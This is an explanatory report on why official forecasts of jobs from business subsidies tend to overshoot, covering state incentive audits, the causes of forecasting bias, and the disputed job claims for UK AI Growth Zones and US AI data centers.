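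### Meeting a target that can move

Raghunandan's sample had better results than Michigan's. Among subsidies to publicly traded American companies from 2004 to 2015, 63% met their job targets. This figure is the share of deals that succeeded, not the share of jobs delivered, so it isn't comparable with North Carolina's 0.48. Duke University's *When Do Firms Deliver on the Jobs They Promise* (2022), a summary by the researchers, calls 63% a likely upper bound for subsidies in general because they could study only those with published results.

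Ohio has a lower success rate. A 2021 law requires its auditor to review companies' records every year, so the auditor doesn't review only troubled deals. The Ohio Auditor of State's *Report Shows Lack of Compliance Among Companies that Received State Loans* (2025) found that 39 of 60 companies had missed their commitments on jobs or payroll. The auditor's previous review, *Independent Accountant's Report on Applying Agreed-Upon Procedures*, found shortfalls in 36 of 67 awards. Across both reviews, about 41% of the awards met every target.

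An Ohio deal that missed its job target can still have produced many jobs. Signal Ohio's *Most job creation tax credits failed to create Ohio jobs as promised* describes one Carvana project with 60% of the promised jobs but 108% of the promised payroll. The audit found that the online pharmacy Truepill had created none of the 120 jobs it promised, though its successor company said it had added more than 80 in the Cincinnati area.

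Ohio's auditors compared results with each agreement "as modified", which can hide a shortfall from the original promise. If a company promises 500 jobs, renegotiates to 200 and hires 200, it complies fully but delivers 40% of the original forecast. Renegotiation seems to be common in Texas. Nonprofit Quarterly reports that the researchers Jensen and Thrall found 46 of 165 companies had renegotiated their deals with the state, usually to promise fewer jobs, change the hiring schedule or change how they counted workers.

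The outcome data can also be misleading. Michigan officials told legislators that companies with completed energy-technology grants had met 75% of their job projections. State auditors put the figure at 19% after leaving out one bankrupt company, according to Michigan Public (2013). Only eight grants had been completed, so a single company could change the result this much.

### How often the subsidy made the difference

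These samples count jobs that companies created, but many companies would have hired without a subsidy. In *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (2018), Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, reviewed 34 estimates from 30 American studies of how often incentives changed a company's decision to locate, expand or stay somewhere. He concluded that typical incentives probably change between 2% and 25% of these decisions, and that many of the studies overestimate the effect.

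Suppose a state announces 10,000 jobs and companies create 48% of them, as in North Carolina's ended deals. If the subsidy was decisive for between 2% and 25% of those 4,800 jobs, it added about 100 to 1,200 jobs to the state, or roughly 1% to 12% of the number announced. This assumes that companies that kept their promises were as likely as others to need the subsidy.

Much larger subsidies seem to change more decisions. Bartik, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of State and Local Incentives*, studied 50 large clean-energy projects and estimated a median probability of 78% that a project depended on its incentives. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 4,800 jobs would be additional. The median incentive was around $385,000 per job (Bartik 2026, slides on the study with the same title), compared with about $14,000 for North Carolina's completed grants. RMI, a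 clean-energy organization, helped fund the research. The team selected projects based on whether it could find good information on their incentives, not on their results.

The 12 projects with the most incentive money per job all left state residents worse off, partly because paying for incentives destroys other jobs. A modest program, by contrast, can miss its job forecast and still be cheap. WKAR's *Research group says MEGA tax credit boon for state* (2010) reports an Upjohn estimate that Michigan's much-criticized credits created at least 18,000 jobs at a net cost of about $3,490 per job. Because companies received credits only for jobs they reported, the state lost little when they created fewer than promised.

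Bartik's percentages measure whether a subsidy brought a project to a particular place. If a national government used the 78% figure for its own forecast, it would count some jobs that had only moved within the country.

### How far to trust a discount

The large samples, which were not chosen for their failures, support the view that job promises are usually too high. Forecasts would have to be cut by half to fit North Carolina's record and by about 80% to fit Michigan's, so the samples don't support one standard discount. The two states had different economies and rules, and a new program could resemble either or neither.

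An average is also a poor guide to one project. In North Carolina, completed deals produced more jobs than required and those that never earned a payment produced almost none, so relatively few may end up close to 48%. The total across many deals is easier to predict only if no single deal dominates it. Of the 24,514 direct jobs that companies targeted under North Carolina's 2025 grants, 14,564 are at one aircraft maker, JetZero, so whether that year's total is reached will depend mainly on whether JetZero builds its factory.

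The discount applies only to direct jobs at subsidized companies, because those are the jobs the states counted. North Carolina's forecast for 2025 also includes 28,222 jobs at suppliers and in the wider economy, which is more than the number of direct jobs. Companies don't report these additional jobs. Slattery and Zidar (2020), in *Evaluating State and Local Business Tax Incentives*, compared places that won a subsidized company with the runners-up. They found job gains in the company's own industry but only weak evidence of gains in others. Halving a total that includes these multiplier jobs would therefore assume that the forecasts for them are as reliable as those for direct jobs, but the evidence for them is weaker.

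## The incentives behind the numbers

A company that promises 1,000 jobs and creates 480 may have lied, or it may have believed its own plan. Officials may also have chosen it over its rivals because its estimate happened to be too high. The shortfall looks the same in every case, so a low realization ratio doesn't show that anyone was dishonest.

### From application form to press release

The applicant makes the first job forecast and has the most to gain from a high one, because promising more jobs strengthens the application. If the forecast is wrong, the applicant may lose only the payments for jobs it never created. Solyndra, the solar-panel maker that defaulted on its federal loan guarantee, is an extreme case. After a four-year investigation, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General concluded in *The Department of Energy's Loan Guarantee to Solyndra, Inc* (2015) that the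 company had made inaccurate and misleading statements both in its application and while it was drawing the money. Taxpayers lost more than $500 million, and 1,100 employees lost their jobs. The case shows how unreliable an applicant's statements can be when a lot of money depends on them, although the finding isn't specifically about job forecasts.

The agency can lower the number, but it has little reason to. A large total helps it defend its budget, and by the time anyone can count the jobs, the officials who approved the grant may have moved on. The inspector general found that the Energy Department missed several chances to notice that Solyndra's statements were unreliable. GAO's *DOE Loan Guarantees* (2012) reports that staff departed from their own review process on 11 of the 13 applications it examined. Still, the department had guaranteed loans for only 7% of 460 applications and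 conditionally agreed to another 2%, and private lenders thought its official process was at least as strict as their own. An agency can also influence the later evaluation, as NTIA did when it chose which broadband projects its contractor would study.

A minister gets the credit on the day of the announcement and may well have left office by the forecast's target date. Finance ministries have more reason to be skeptical because they provide the money, but the Treasury itself wanted quick jobs from the Green Homes Grant.

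Press releases often omit the conditions attached to a forecast. The Irish government cited 900,000 technology vacancies in Europe without the original "up to", and British ministers have repeated developers' job figures for AI data centers. Access Magazine (2016), in a comment on transport forecasts, argues that once politicians, interest groups and the media treat a forecast as a hard fact, "projects follow by sheer momentum". Most of the people harmed by a wrong forecast had no part in making it. They include taxpayers, workers who trained for jobs that never came, and towns that bought land for a factory, as in Wisconsin.

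### Honest optimism

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take or what it will cost, even when one knows that similar projects overran. Kahneman and Tversky blamed the habit of thinking through the steps of a plan instead of asking how such plans usually turn out.

Suppose a factory will open only if ten things go right, such as the permits, the financing and the first big order. Each has a 95% chance, and they are independent. The chance that all ten go right is

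0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

The applicant has no reason to expect any particular failure, yet the plan fails 40% of the time. An applicant who reports only the jobs the plan would create if it succeeded will overstate the average result without lying. North Carolina's grants fit this pattern, since completed deals produced more jobs than required and many others produced almost none.

Kahneman and Tversky noted that the planning fallacy often occurs even when people are penalized for underestimating. Experience may not prevent it either. Buehler et al. (1994) describe people who are fairly pessimistic about such predictions in general but optimistic about their own next task.

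### Deliberate overstatement

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects at Oxford, thinks optimism explains too little of the error in forecasts. He argues that promoters knowingly distort forecasts to win approval, which he calls strategic misrepresentation. *Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2013) reports that rail projects on average cost 45% more and carried 51% fewer passengers than forecast, and that cost estimates had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg argues that honest mistakes would include both overestimates and underestimates, and that experts would have learned from them.

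Road traffic forecasts, by contrast, were often wrong but were too low about as often as too high. If forecasters were simply optimistic, road forecasts should have been too high as well, so the difference favors an explanation based on incentives. People may also have driven more than anyone expected.

*Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why cost estimates were always too low. The engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

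Kahneman and a colleague answered an earlier version of the argument by saying that experts don't necessarily learn from other people's mistakes. After further discussions, Flyvbjerg and Kahneman agreed that optimism and politics were both right as explanations. They expected optimism to dominate in small projects and politics in big ones, where a minister or chief executive badly wants approval. The two may be hard to separate because, as Access Magazine suggests, forecasters who need a high number can convince themselves that it's true.

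### Selection

A government can end up with inflated forecasts even if every applicant is honest and accurate on average. Suppose ten companies apply for one grant. Each would create 1,000 jobs, and each estimates this honestly, but with random errors that have a standard deviation of 300. The highest of ten normally distributed estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's estimate averages

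1,000 + 1.54 × 300 ≈ 1,460 jobs.

The government that picks it will announce 46% too many jobs, though nobody lied. The size of the error depends on how selective the government is and how much the projects really differ:

| Ten applicants | Average estimate of those chosen | Jobs they create | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical projects, highest estimate chosen | 1,462 | 1,000 | 46% |
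| Identical projects, three highest chosen | 1,320 | 1,000 | 32% |
| Projects that truly differ (standard deviation 300), highest chosen | 1,653 | 1,326 | 25% |

In the last case, choosing the highest estimate still produces more jobs on average than choosing at random, 1,326 compared with 1,000.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, tested this effect on 461 road and rail projects that had competed for places in Sweden's transport plan. They treated the official costs and benefits as true, added random errors, and picked the 100 projects that then looked best. The chosen projects' benefits were overstated by about 15% when the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, and by around 30% when it was 50%. This refutes Flyvbjerg's argument that honest errors would average zero among the projects that get built. But Eliasson and Fosgerau don't claim to have refuted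 his conclusion, and they say there is substantial evidence of deception.

Selection alone is unlikely to explain the worst job forecasts. In the example with identical projects, the winner's realization ratio is 0.68. For the ratio to fall to North Carolina's 0.48, the forecast errors would need a standard deviation of about 700 jobs on a true figure of 1,000. For it to fall to Michigan's 0.19, the standard deviation would have to be about 2,800 jobs. Estimates that inaccurate would be nearly worthless, and neither state just chose the highest of ten job promises.

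### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something different about evidence that governments could collect:

| Evidence | Optimism | Deliberate overstatement | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts by rejected applicants | Too high | Too high | Slightly too low |
| Estimates in private documents | As high as the public ones | Lower than the public ones | As high as the public ones |
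| A penalty for missing the forecast | Little effect | Lower forecasts | Little effect |
| Choosing winners at random | Winners still fall short | Winners still fall short | Shortfall disappears |

Rejected applicants seldom build their projects, so their forecasts are usually impossible to check. For the broadband stimulus, Wallsten proposed that NTIA choose at random among the sound applications. If it had done so and the winners had still fallen short of their forecasts, selection could not have been the reason.

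Private documents are the best evidence of deception, but they can be ambiguous. The investment committee that doubted that the Green Homes Grant could spend its money in time must have expected fewer jobs than the 82,500 the government forecast. That doesn't prove that whoever calculated the forecast disbelieved it.

The timing of errors also helps explain them. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed Swedish projects from their first appearance in the national plan. Estimated costs rose by an average of 28% when a project moved from early to late planning, but by only 7% between the final go-ahead and completion. A minority of projects with huge increases accounted for most of the rise. If all promoters had understated their costs by a similar amount, the increases would have been more even. Eliasson mainly blames early commitment, because governments rarely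 cancel a project once it is in the plan, even if its cost rises. That also gives promoters a reason to start with a low estimate.

### What voters reward

Politicians can gain votes by helping to pay for jobs, even when the payment makes no difference to where the jobs go. In *Pass the Bucks*, Jensen, Malesky and colleagues asked 1,974 Americans in 2009 to imagine that their state had competed for a factory with 1,000 jobs. The researchers randomly varied whether the state won the factory and whether it had offered a bigger tax incentive than its rivals, then asked respondents whether they would be more likely to vote for the governor as a result.

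When the state lost the factory without offering a bigger incentive, about 14.5% said yes. When it lost after offering one, 19.6% did, and the gain was about twice as large among political independents. Winning the factory mattered much more, raising the share to 35% even without a bigger incentive. The paper reports 42.7% for winning with a bigger incentive, but that figure seems to omit one term of the statistical model. Including that term gives about 35%, so the incentive added almost nothing when the state won, which matches the raw averages.

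The experiment supports the idea that governors can use incentives to avoid blame. It is weaker evidence that they gain by exaggerating, because all participants read about the same 1,000 jobs, so the experiment didn't test whether promising 2,000 would have won more votes. The factory was also hypothetical, and people may react less strongly to a real announcement that appears among other news.

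Jensen and Malesky's *Incentives to Pander* applies the theory to Kansas City, which straddles the Kansas-Missouri border. From 2010 to 2012, 67 companies received $312 million in incentives to move across the state line or stay where they were. The restaurant chain Applebee's moved its headquarters and 390 jobs to the Missouri side, soon cut them to 90, and left for California in 2015. According to a review of the book by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, employers of 3,200 workers moved to Kansas and employers of 2,800 moved to Missouri. The two states could therefore announce 6,000 jobs between them, although the moves gave Kansas a net gain of 400 and added no jobs to the city as a whole.

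Jensen and Malesky found little sign of bribery, which would be a simpler explanation. Only four of the 67 companies had given money to the governors' campaigns. Recipients' political contributions averaged less than $3,000, while the average incentive was over $4 million. Jensen and Malesky acknowledge that companies could have returned the favor in ways that are harder to trace.

The political benefit disappears when people hear about the cost in higher taxes or lower school spending, according to an interview that the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, published about the book. In another American survey experiment, Stefano Jud of Emory University found that voters care about how much a foreign company's project would improve local living standards. A politician who backs a poor project can lose support. This could discourage bad deals, but it could also encourage politicians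 to promote poor projects with high job forecasts.

### Optimism in official budgets

Baseline forecasts can be too optimistic as well. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries, 26 of them in Europe. On average, governments expected healthier budgets and faster growth than they got, and the errors grew with distance:

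| Years ahead | Budget balance too high by (% of GDP) | Annual growth too high by (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Errors in growth forecasts explain much of the error in budget forecasts. For each percentage point by which growth fell short of its forecast, the budget balance was worse than forecast by about half a percent of GDP. In forecasts made three years ahead, the growth error would therefore account for roughly 0.9 percentage points of the budget error of 1.5 percent of GDP.

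Selection among rival projects can't explain these results, because a government has only one economy to forecast and publishes a forecast every year. The remaining explanations are optimism, politics and bad luck. The errors were larger in booms, which fits officials who honestly expect good times to last. Politics better explains why the bias was worse in euro countries, whose budget rules limit deficits to 3% of GDP. Forecasting a lower deficit was easier than cutting spending, and *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, a follow-up, reports that most euro governments with deficits above the limit kept forecasting that they would soon be below it.

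Bad luck probably made the averages worse, since the data mostly cover 1999 to 2011, a period that includes the financial crisis. But Chile went through the same crisis without making overly optimistic forecasts, and Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were too pessimistic about their budgets. Frankel studied budgets and growth, not employment or productivity, so his results don't show how far a job forecast is likely to miss.

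### Defenses of a high number

A high jobs figure can be a target rather than a forecast. Frankel notes that officials who write a budget may expect some slippage and set an ambitious goal to get the best result they can. A jobs target could motivate agencies in the same way, but a college deciding how many technicians to train needs a forecast. The Scottish Government's figure of 60,000 low-carbon jobs was both, which made it hard to use as either. Publishing a separate forecast and target would solve this with little extra work, although the target might then look less impressive.

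A bolder defense is that useful projects get built because planners don't know how hard they will be. The economist Albert Hirschman studied eleven World Bank projects and argued in 1967 that planners underestimate both the difficulties ahead and their own ability to solve them, so they start projects they would otherwise have avoided. He called this the "hiding hand". One of his examples was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh that lost its supply of bamboo and then found other sources.

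Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein replied to Hirschman in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2016). Using a much larger sample, they found that planners who underestimate costs usually overestimate benefits too, so unexpected benefits rarely make up for the extra costs. Comparing results with the original forecast can miss unplanned benefits, which were part of Hirschman's point. But his argument is still a poor defense of inflated job numbers, because he was defending hidden difficulties and an inflated job number is an exaggerated benefit. Inflated numbers can also win a project money that would have gone to a better one, which Flyvbjerg calls the survival of the "un-fittest".

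The most practical defense of overstated job forecasts is that they do little harm if companies have to repay money for missing jobs, or receive it only after hiring. Paying only after hiring protected the state of Wisconsin in the Foxconn deal, but it doesn't help local governments or workers who planned around the jobs.

### Which remedies work

Repayment clauses and payment on results protect public money, but there is little sign that they make forecasts accurate. North Carolina pays companies only if they hire, yet companies whose deals have ended created only about half the required jobs. A company that loses only the unearned part of its grant has no reason to promise less. It would have a reason if each missing job also reduced the payment for the jobs it did create. But companies might then promise too little, and states could give up the penalty in a renegotiation, as often happens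 with job targets in Texas.

The evidence for independent review is better. Since 2000 Chile has used expert panels, insulated from politicians, to estimate the long-run trends behind its budget. Frankel credits the panels for Chile's unbiased forecasts, though one country's experience isn't proof. Norway introduced outside checks on the early cost estimates of infrastructure projects, and Eliasson cites research showing that overruns then fell sharply. These reviewers had a formal role in the decision, unlike a consultant hired to support an application.

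Some evidence also supports using past results to adjust forecasts. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a version of this in 1977 and warned that nobody had systematically evaluated it. Flyvbjerg later developed it into reference class forecasting, in which planners adjust a new estimate using results from similar completed projects. Eliasson cites a study that found smaller cost overruns after Britain adopted the method. As in Norway, the evidence is about construction costs, and the method could work differently for job forecasts.

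A standard discount corrects the total but doesn't improve the choice of projects. If officials divide all ten estimates in the earlier example by 1.46, the winner's forecast will be right on average, but the same company will win. Applicants who know that officials will halve their numbers may double them first. Eliasson and Fosgerau show that requiring more favorable forecasts for approval worsens the bias among approved projects, because it favors projects whose errors happen to make them look best.

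Publishing the method helps outsiders find mistakes, but there is little evidence that it lowers forecasts. Pollin and colleagues published their assumptions for the Inflation Reduction Act, so anyone could see how much the total depended on loan guarantees, but the headline figure of nine million jobs circulated anyway. Publishing the cost beside the jobs may do more, if voters react as they did in the surveys.

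Eliasson proposes delaying the final decision until planners know the costs and benefits better, and canceling projects that no longer look worthwhile. For a jobs program, that could mean funding a small first stage and counting the workers before paying for the rest. This would be hard after a minister has announced the full number of jobs, because canceling the project would then look like cutting those jobs, even though they had never been created.

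## Job promises for AI data centers

The British government expects more than 15,000 jobs from its five AI Growth Zones, areas where it offers data centers faster grid connections and help with electricity costs. Most of that total seems to come from one company's plan for one site, which officials scaled up or down for other places. The zones are too new for a fair comparison of actual jobs with forecast jobs. But public documents show how officials calculated the numbers, and American projects give some idea of how many people a large data center employs.

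### From the developer to the minister

The site is at Cambois, near Blyth in Northumberland. An earlier plan for a battery factory there, with 3,000 jobs on site and 5,000 at suppliers, fell through. In April 2024 the leader of the county council, Glen Sanderson, said that a data center campus there would bring 1,600 direct jobs, 1,200 of them in construction, according to the Evening Chronicle's *Possible £10bn investment into region welcomed* (2024). He also expected more than 2,700 indirect jobs.

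That September the American investment firm Blackstone confirmed it would spend £10 billion on the campus, and the government put the number of jobs at about 4,000. The BBC's *Questions over AI centre's 4,000 jobs claim* reported that this figure appeared to include the 2,700 indirect jobs, and that nobody had explained what or where those jobs would be. The local MP, Ian Lavery, had asked the House of Commons Library, Parliament's research service, about big data centers in general. It told him to expect about 1,600 workers during construction and 150 afterwards.

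Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, asked the government for its source. According to Foxglove, a technology campaign group, the government named Northumberland County Council. Foxglove then made a freedom of information request for the council's evidence. The council replied that the planning application included "the developer's evidence" on jobs (Northumberland County Council, 2025). QTS, the Blackstone subsidiary developing the site, needed the council's permission to build.

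Foxglove accuses ministers of "laundering the sales pitch" of a company with a financial interest. Its complaint about independence is fair, since neither the council nor the government seems to have made its own estimate, but that doesn't show the number is wrong. QTS knows how many technicians it plans to employ, but much less about hiring at other firms, which accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total.

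### Why the multiplier doesn't give 4,000

In November 2025 the government announced "more than 5,000 new jobs for local communities" from a zone in South Wales. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology explained how it reached this figure in *Our response to your freedom of information request* (2025). Officials started with the 1,200 construction jobs and 400 operating jobs at Cambois, scaled them up because the South Wales sites would have a higher capacity, and then multiplied the result by roughly 1.5 to 1.6 to include jobs at other firms.

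Applied to Cambois itself, that multiplier falls well short of 4,000:

1,600 × 1.5 = 2,400 jobs

1,600 × 1.6 = 2,560 jobs

The 4,000 must have come from adding the developer's indirect jobs to its direct ones, which gives 1,600 + 2,700 = 4,300 and implies a multiplier of about 2.7. The government used a much lower multiplier for South Wales than for Northumberland, although it based both figures on the same 1,600 jobs. By the department's method, the Welsh zone has to be about twice as large as the Northumberland one, though comparing 5,000 with 4,000 would suggest it was only about a quarter larger.

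The letter gives no capacity for Cambois and only "hundreds of megawatts" for South Wales, so outsiders can't check the scaling. (A data center's capacity is the most power it can draw, measured in megawatts.) The department called its multiplier conservative, with some justification, since it is well below the median in economic studies of data centers. The scaling is harder to defend because it assumes that twice the capacity needs twice the staff, and evidence from larger sites suggests otherwise.

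Officials also compared their result with other estimates, including a report from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The link to that report in the department's letter ends with a tag naming ChatGPT. ChatGPT adds this tag to links in its answers so that websites can see where their visitors come from. The tag is good evidence that somebody found the report through ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT calculated the 5,000 or wrote the letter, or that officials failed to read the report. The letter is dated four weeks after the press release, so the search may have come after the announcement.

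However officials found it, the Chamber's report was a poor check. It describes a "typical" data center of 15,300 square meters that supports 157 jobs once built. Cambois could cover up to 540,000 square meters, according to Northumberland County Council, so the Chamber's ratio would give

540,000 ÷ 15,300 × 157 ≈ 5,500 jobs.

QTS plans for 400 jobs at Cambois. Some of the 157 jobs may be off site, but that can hardly explain a gap this large. If officials had tested the Chamber's ratio on Cambois first, they would have seen that it doesn't work for very large campuses.

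### The other zones

Two zones have the same headline figure of 3,400 jobs, but from different sources. One is Lanarkshire, in Scotland, where the company DataVita is developing a site with up to 500 megawatts of computing. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that the technology department admitted getting Lanarkshire's figure by scaling down the one for the North East. EuropeanPowell, who writes a newsletter about data centers, was summarizing *Zoned Out* (2026), a report by the anti-corruption group Spotlight on Corruption, and had advised on that report. A council in Lanarkshire later claimed 7,000 jobs, about twice the government's figure.

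North Wales is the other zone promised 3,400 jobs, and the only one for which the government commissioned an outside estimate, from the consultancy Oxford Economics. An outside estimate provides a second opinion, but it can still be wrong, especially if the consultants rely on the developer's plans.

| Zone | Jobs announced | Reported source |
|---|---|---|
| North East (includes Cambois) | Over 4,000, later 5,000 | The developer |
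| South Wales | More than 5,000 | Cambois, scaled up |
| Lanarkshire | More than 3,400 | North East, scaled down |
| North Wales | More than 3,400 | Oxford Economics |

The four figures total 15,800 to 16,800 jobs, excluding Oxfordshire, the fifth zone. If the official total of "more than 15,000" was reached by adding figures like these, about four-fifths of it depends on what QTS expected at Cambois. An error in that estimate would affect three zones at once, so the total is less reliable than a sum of five independent estimates would be.

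The official announcement for Lanarkshire, reprinted by WiredGov as *Lanarkshire announced as next AI Growth Zone* (2026), includes around 800 "high-value AI roles" in research, engineering and data center operations. That figure can't come from scaling down Cambois, which has only 400 operating jobs. The 800 may include researchers at companies that officials hope will move nearby, and those jobs are much less certain than jobs at the data center itself.

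It is also unclear how many of the jobs depend on the zones. According to EuropeanPowell, ten large data centers in the North East already had planning permission six months before the government designated the zone, and no more were planned. The jobs at those sites count as deadweight, meaning they would have existed without the zone, unless the data centers needed faster grid connections or cheaper power to go ahead. They might have, since developers can wait years for a connection, but the government would need to show that before crediting the zone with all 5,000 jobs.

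### Fifteen thousand jobs that nobody has counted

The official wording changed between January and March 2026. In January, a minister's statement published by UK Parliament said the zones were expected to support "up to 15,000 jobs". On March 18, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told MPs that the government had already launched five zones, "creating 15,000 jobs" (Hansard). Eight days later, one of her junior ministers, Narayan (2026), put the number at "more than 15,000" in a written answer, *AI Growth Zones*, but said that people should treat the figures as "projections rather than firm forecasts".

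Narayan said that the project teams had supplied the information, that the total included construction and supplier jobs, and that full delivery would take until the early 2030s. He also said that the department had no comprehensive data on jobs created so far. Kendall may have meant that the zones would eventually create 15,000 jobs, but her department could not have told her how many existed when she spoke.

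There is still no total to compare with the 15,000. *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?*, a September 2026 review of the program's progress by the political monitoring firm Dods Political Intelligence, describes the published numbers as mainly "commitments and forecasts". Some work has begun, including the expansion of an existing data center in Lanarkshire with £300 million of financing. Even when the zones are finished, official statistics may not show how many jobs they created, because Britain has no industry code for data centers. The government could solve this now by requiring each developer to report its payroll and its contractors' hours every year.

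After the countryside charity Action to Protect Rural Scotland called the government's job figures for data centers "hugely inflated", a spokesperson accused the charity of misrepresenting the usual way of counting jobs on large projects. According to STV News' *Ministers accused of using ‘hugely inflated’ jobs figures for data centres*, the spokesperson said the government had never claimed that "thousands of people" would work inside a data center every day. The figures include jobs in construction, suppliers and the wider economy. The government thinks it is wrong to judge data centers only by their permanent staff, since they are infrastructure like power lines. It argues that without them, Britain would send the jobs abroad and buy the computing from there.

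The government is right that its total was never a count of on-site staff. But the South Wales press release promised the jobs to "local communities", and Dods reports that the government made no specific assumptions about where the indirect jobs would be. At a multiplier of 1.5 to 1.6, 1,700 to 1,900 of the 5,000 jobs are indirect, and these could be in another part of Britain, for example at a cable factory.

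The infrastructure argument also gives the government a reason to stop presenting jobs as the main benefit of data centers. *Data centres*, by the consultancy Frontier Economics, argues that at national level the workers a data center needs are, if anything, a cost, because they could be doing something else, and that the benefit comes from what other businesses can do with the computing. It adds that a case based on jobs can make a data center look like a bad use of land to local planners, who might get more employment from a warehouse.

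### The industry's 40,000 and Verdant's 10,400

The best-known forecast for the whole of Britain comes from techUK, the technology industry's trade body. In a 2024 press release, *Data centre sector could bring £44 billion to the UK economy*, techUK said that growth in the sector would create 40,200 additional jobs. When a member of the House of Lords asked for an official estimate, a minister answered in July 2025 that the technology department had not made one and cited techUK's instead (Parallel Parliament, *Data Centres*, 2025).

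In September 2026 the environmental think tank Verdant estimated that all the data centers now planned in Britain would directly employ about 10,400 people, roughly a quarter of techUK's forecast. According to the IET, the professional body for engineers, techUK calculated jobs from megawatts of capacity, whereas Verdant used a database of planned sites. Verdant's main complaint, quoted in Chandler's *UK Data Centres Face Job Shortfall & Power Bottlenecks* (2026), is that techUK's forecast is "an extrapolation from older aggregate figures" and is not based on staffing at new facilities.

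Both numbers are forecasts, so dividing 10,400 by 40,200 does not give a realization ratio. They also differ in scope, since Verdant counted permanent staff at sites companies have already planned, while techUK looked ahead to 2035 and so could include sites nobody has proposed yet. *Burnham won’t pause UK data centres as jobs claims disputed* (Stan, 2026) reports that both techUK and the government rejected Verdant's method.

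Still, techUK's forecast is hard to square with its own assumptions about staffing. It assumes an average of 54 direct jobs per data center, according to SQW's *AI Growth Zones*, an article by an economic consultancy. If the 40,200 are all direct jobs, as the minister's answer stated, Britain would need about 740 more data centers of average size:

40,200 ÷ 54 ≈ 744.

Larger sites would need more staff, but not in proportion to their capacity. Kao Data expects its £350 million site in Stockport, which will be the largest in the north of England, to support 80 jobs.

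To its credit, techUK seems to have allowed for a large fall in the number of jobs per unit of capacity. It expected the sector to grow tenfold in a decade, but the 40,200 new jobs would only about double the 43,500 that techUK's *Foundations For The Future* estimates the sector already provides. Whether techUK allowed for a large enough fall depends on staffing at the largest sites, and the United States has more of those.

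The dispute has had little effect on policy so far. On the day Verdant published its estimate, Ian Lavery, the MP who had questioned the 4,000 jobs at Cambois, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a moratorium on new data centers. Burnham declined, saying the centers could attract other investment "over time". That may be true, but neither the 10,400 figure nor the 40,200 figure measures that effect.

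### Stargate and the 57 jobs in Abilene

In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a venture by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to build AI data centers in the United States, and said it would create "over 100,000 American jobs". OpenAI raised that to "hundreds of thousands". Neither said how long the jobs would last. An OpenAI spokesperson later told Bloomberg News that the company meant construction jobs, for electricians, carpenters, laborers and truck drivers.

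An earlier OpenAI proposal gives a way to test this. In November 2024 the company estimated that a campus of 5,000 megawatts, a size nobody had ever built, would create or support over 44,000 jobs in Texas, of which 14,000 would be in construction. That is 2.8 construction jobs per megawatt. At that rate, 100,000 construction jobs would take

100,000 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 36,000 megawatts,

or about seven such campuses. "Hundreds of thousands" would take at least fourteen. A forecaster could reach the total with fewer sites by counting an electrician again at each new building, which would be reasonable for job-years but not for a number of people.

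The first Stargate site is in Abilene, a small city in Texas. City documents required the project to create at least 57 full-time jobs, with an average wage of $57,600. In return, the city cut the site's property taxes by 85% for 20 years. The 57 jobs can't be compared directly with the 100,000 predicted for the national program, because they are a guaranteed minimum of permanent jobs at one site and the prediction consists mostly of temporary work.

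People involved in the project expected more jobs than the minimum. The city's development corporation forecast 100 skilled jobs from the first phase alone, and Crusoe, one of the developers, expected more than 100 technicians, turbine operators and maintenance workers. Crusoe also said over 1,000 construction workers were already on site in January 2025. That was at least ten for each permanent job the development corporation had forecast, and most of the planned capacity was still to be built.

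Abilene's agreement is easier to verify than the British zones' job promises because it sets a minimum number of full-time jobs at a stated wage, which an auditor can check against the payroll. But the minimum is so low that the project could meet it easily and still disappoint anyone who expected a large employer.

### How many people build and run a data center

By 2026 companies had announced enough large projects to show a pattern. The figures in the table come from company and official plans, mostly collected in *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026). Only the construction figure for Abilene counts people already at work.

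| Site | Size | Construction jobs | Operating jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, El Paso, Texas | $10 billion | Over 4,000 at peak | Over 300 |
| Amazon, northwest Louisiana | $18 billion | 2,250 | 750 |
| Microsoft, Pecos, Texas | 2,000 megawatts | Over 6,000 at peak | "Hundreds" |
| Stargate, Abilene, first phase | 200 megawatts | Over 1,000 in early 2025 | About 100 |
| QTS, Cambois | £10 billion | 1,200 | 400 |

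Microsoft expects about three construction jobs per megawatt at the peak at Pecos, close to the 2.8 in OpenAI's proposal. This agreement suggests the ratio is a reasonable guide to the busiest period of a large project. Applying it to the whole construction period would overstate the work, since a site has fewer builders at the start and end.

Operating jobs per megawatt vary much more with size. The first phase at Abilene comes to about 0.5 permanent jobs per megawatt, and Pecos must be below that if "hundreds" means fewer than a thousand. For a typical British data center of 5.7 to 7 megawatts, techUK gives 20 to 88 jobs, or about 3 to 15 per megawatt. Large sites need far fewer people per megawatt, probably because one security team or shift manager can cover more servers.

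For South Wales, the department used techUK's small-site figures as its second check. It reasoned that if a site of about 6 megawatts employs dozens of people, hundreds of megawatts should support thousands of jobs. For a 500-megawatt site, techUK's figures give between 1,400 and 7,700 operating jobs. At Abilene's rate of jobs per megawatt, it would have 250.

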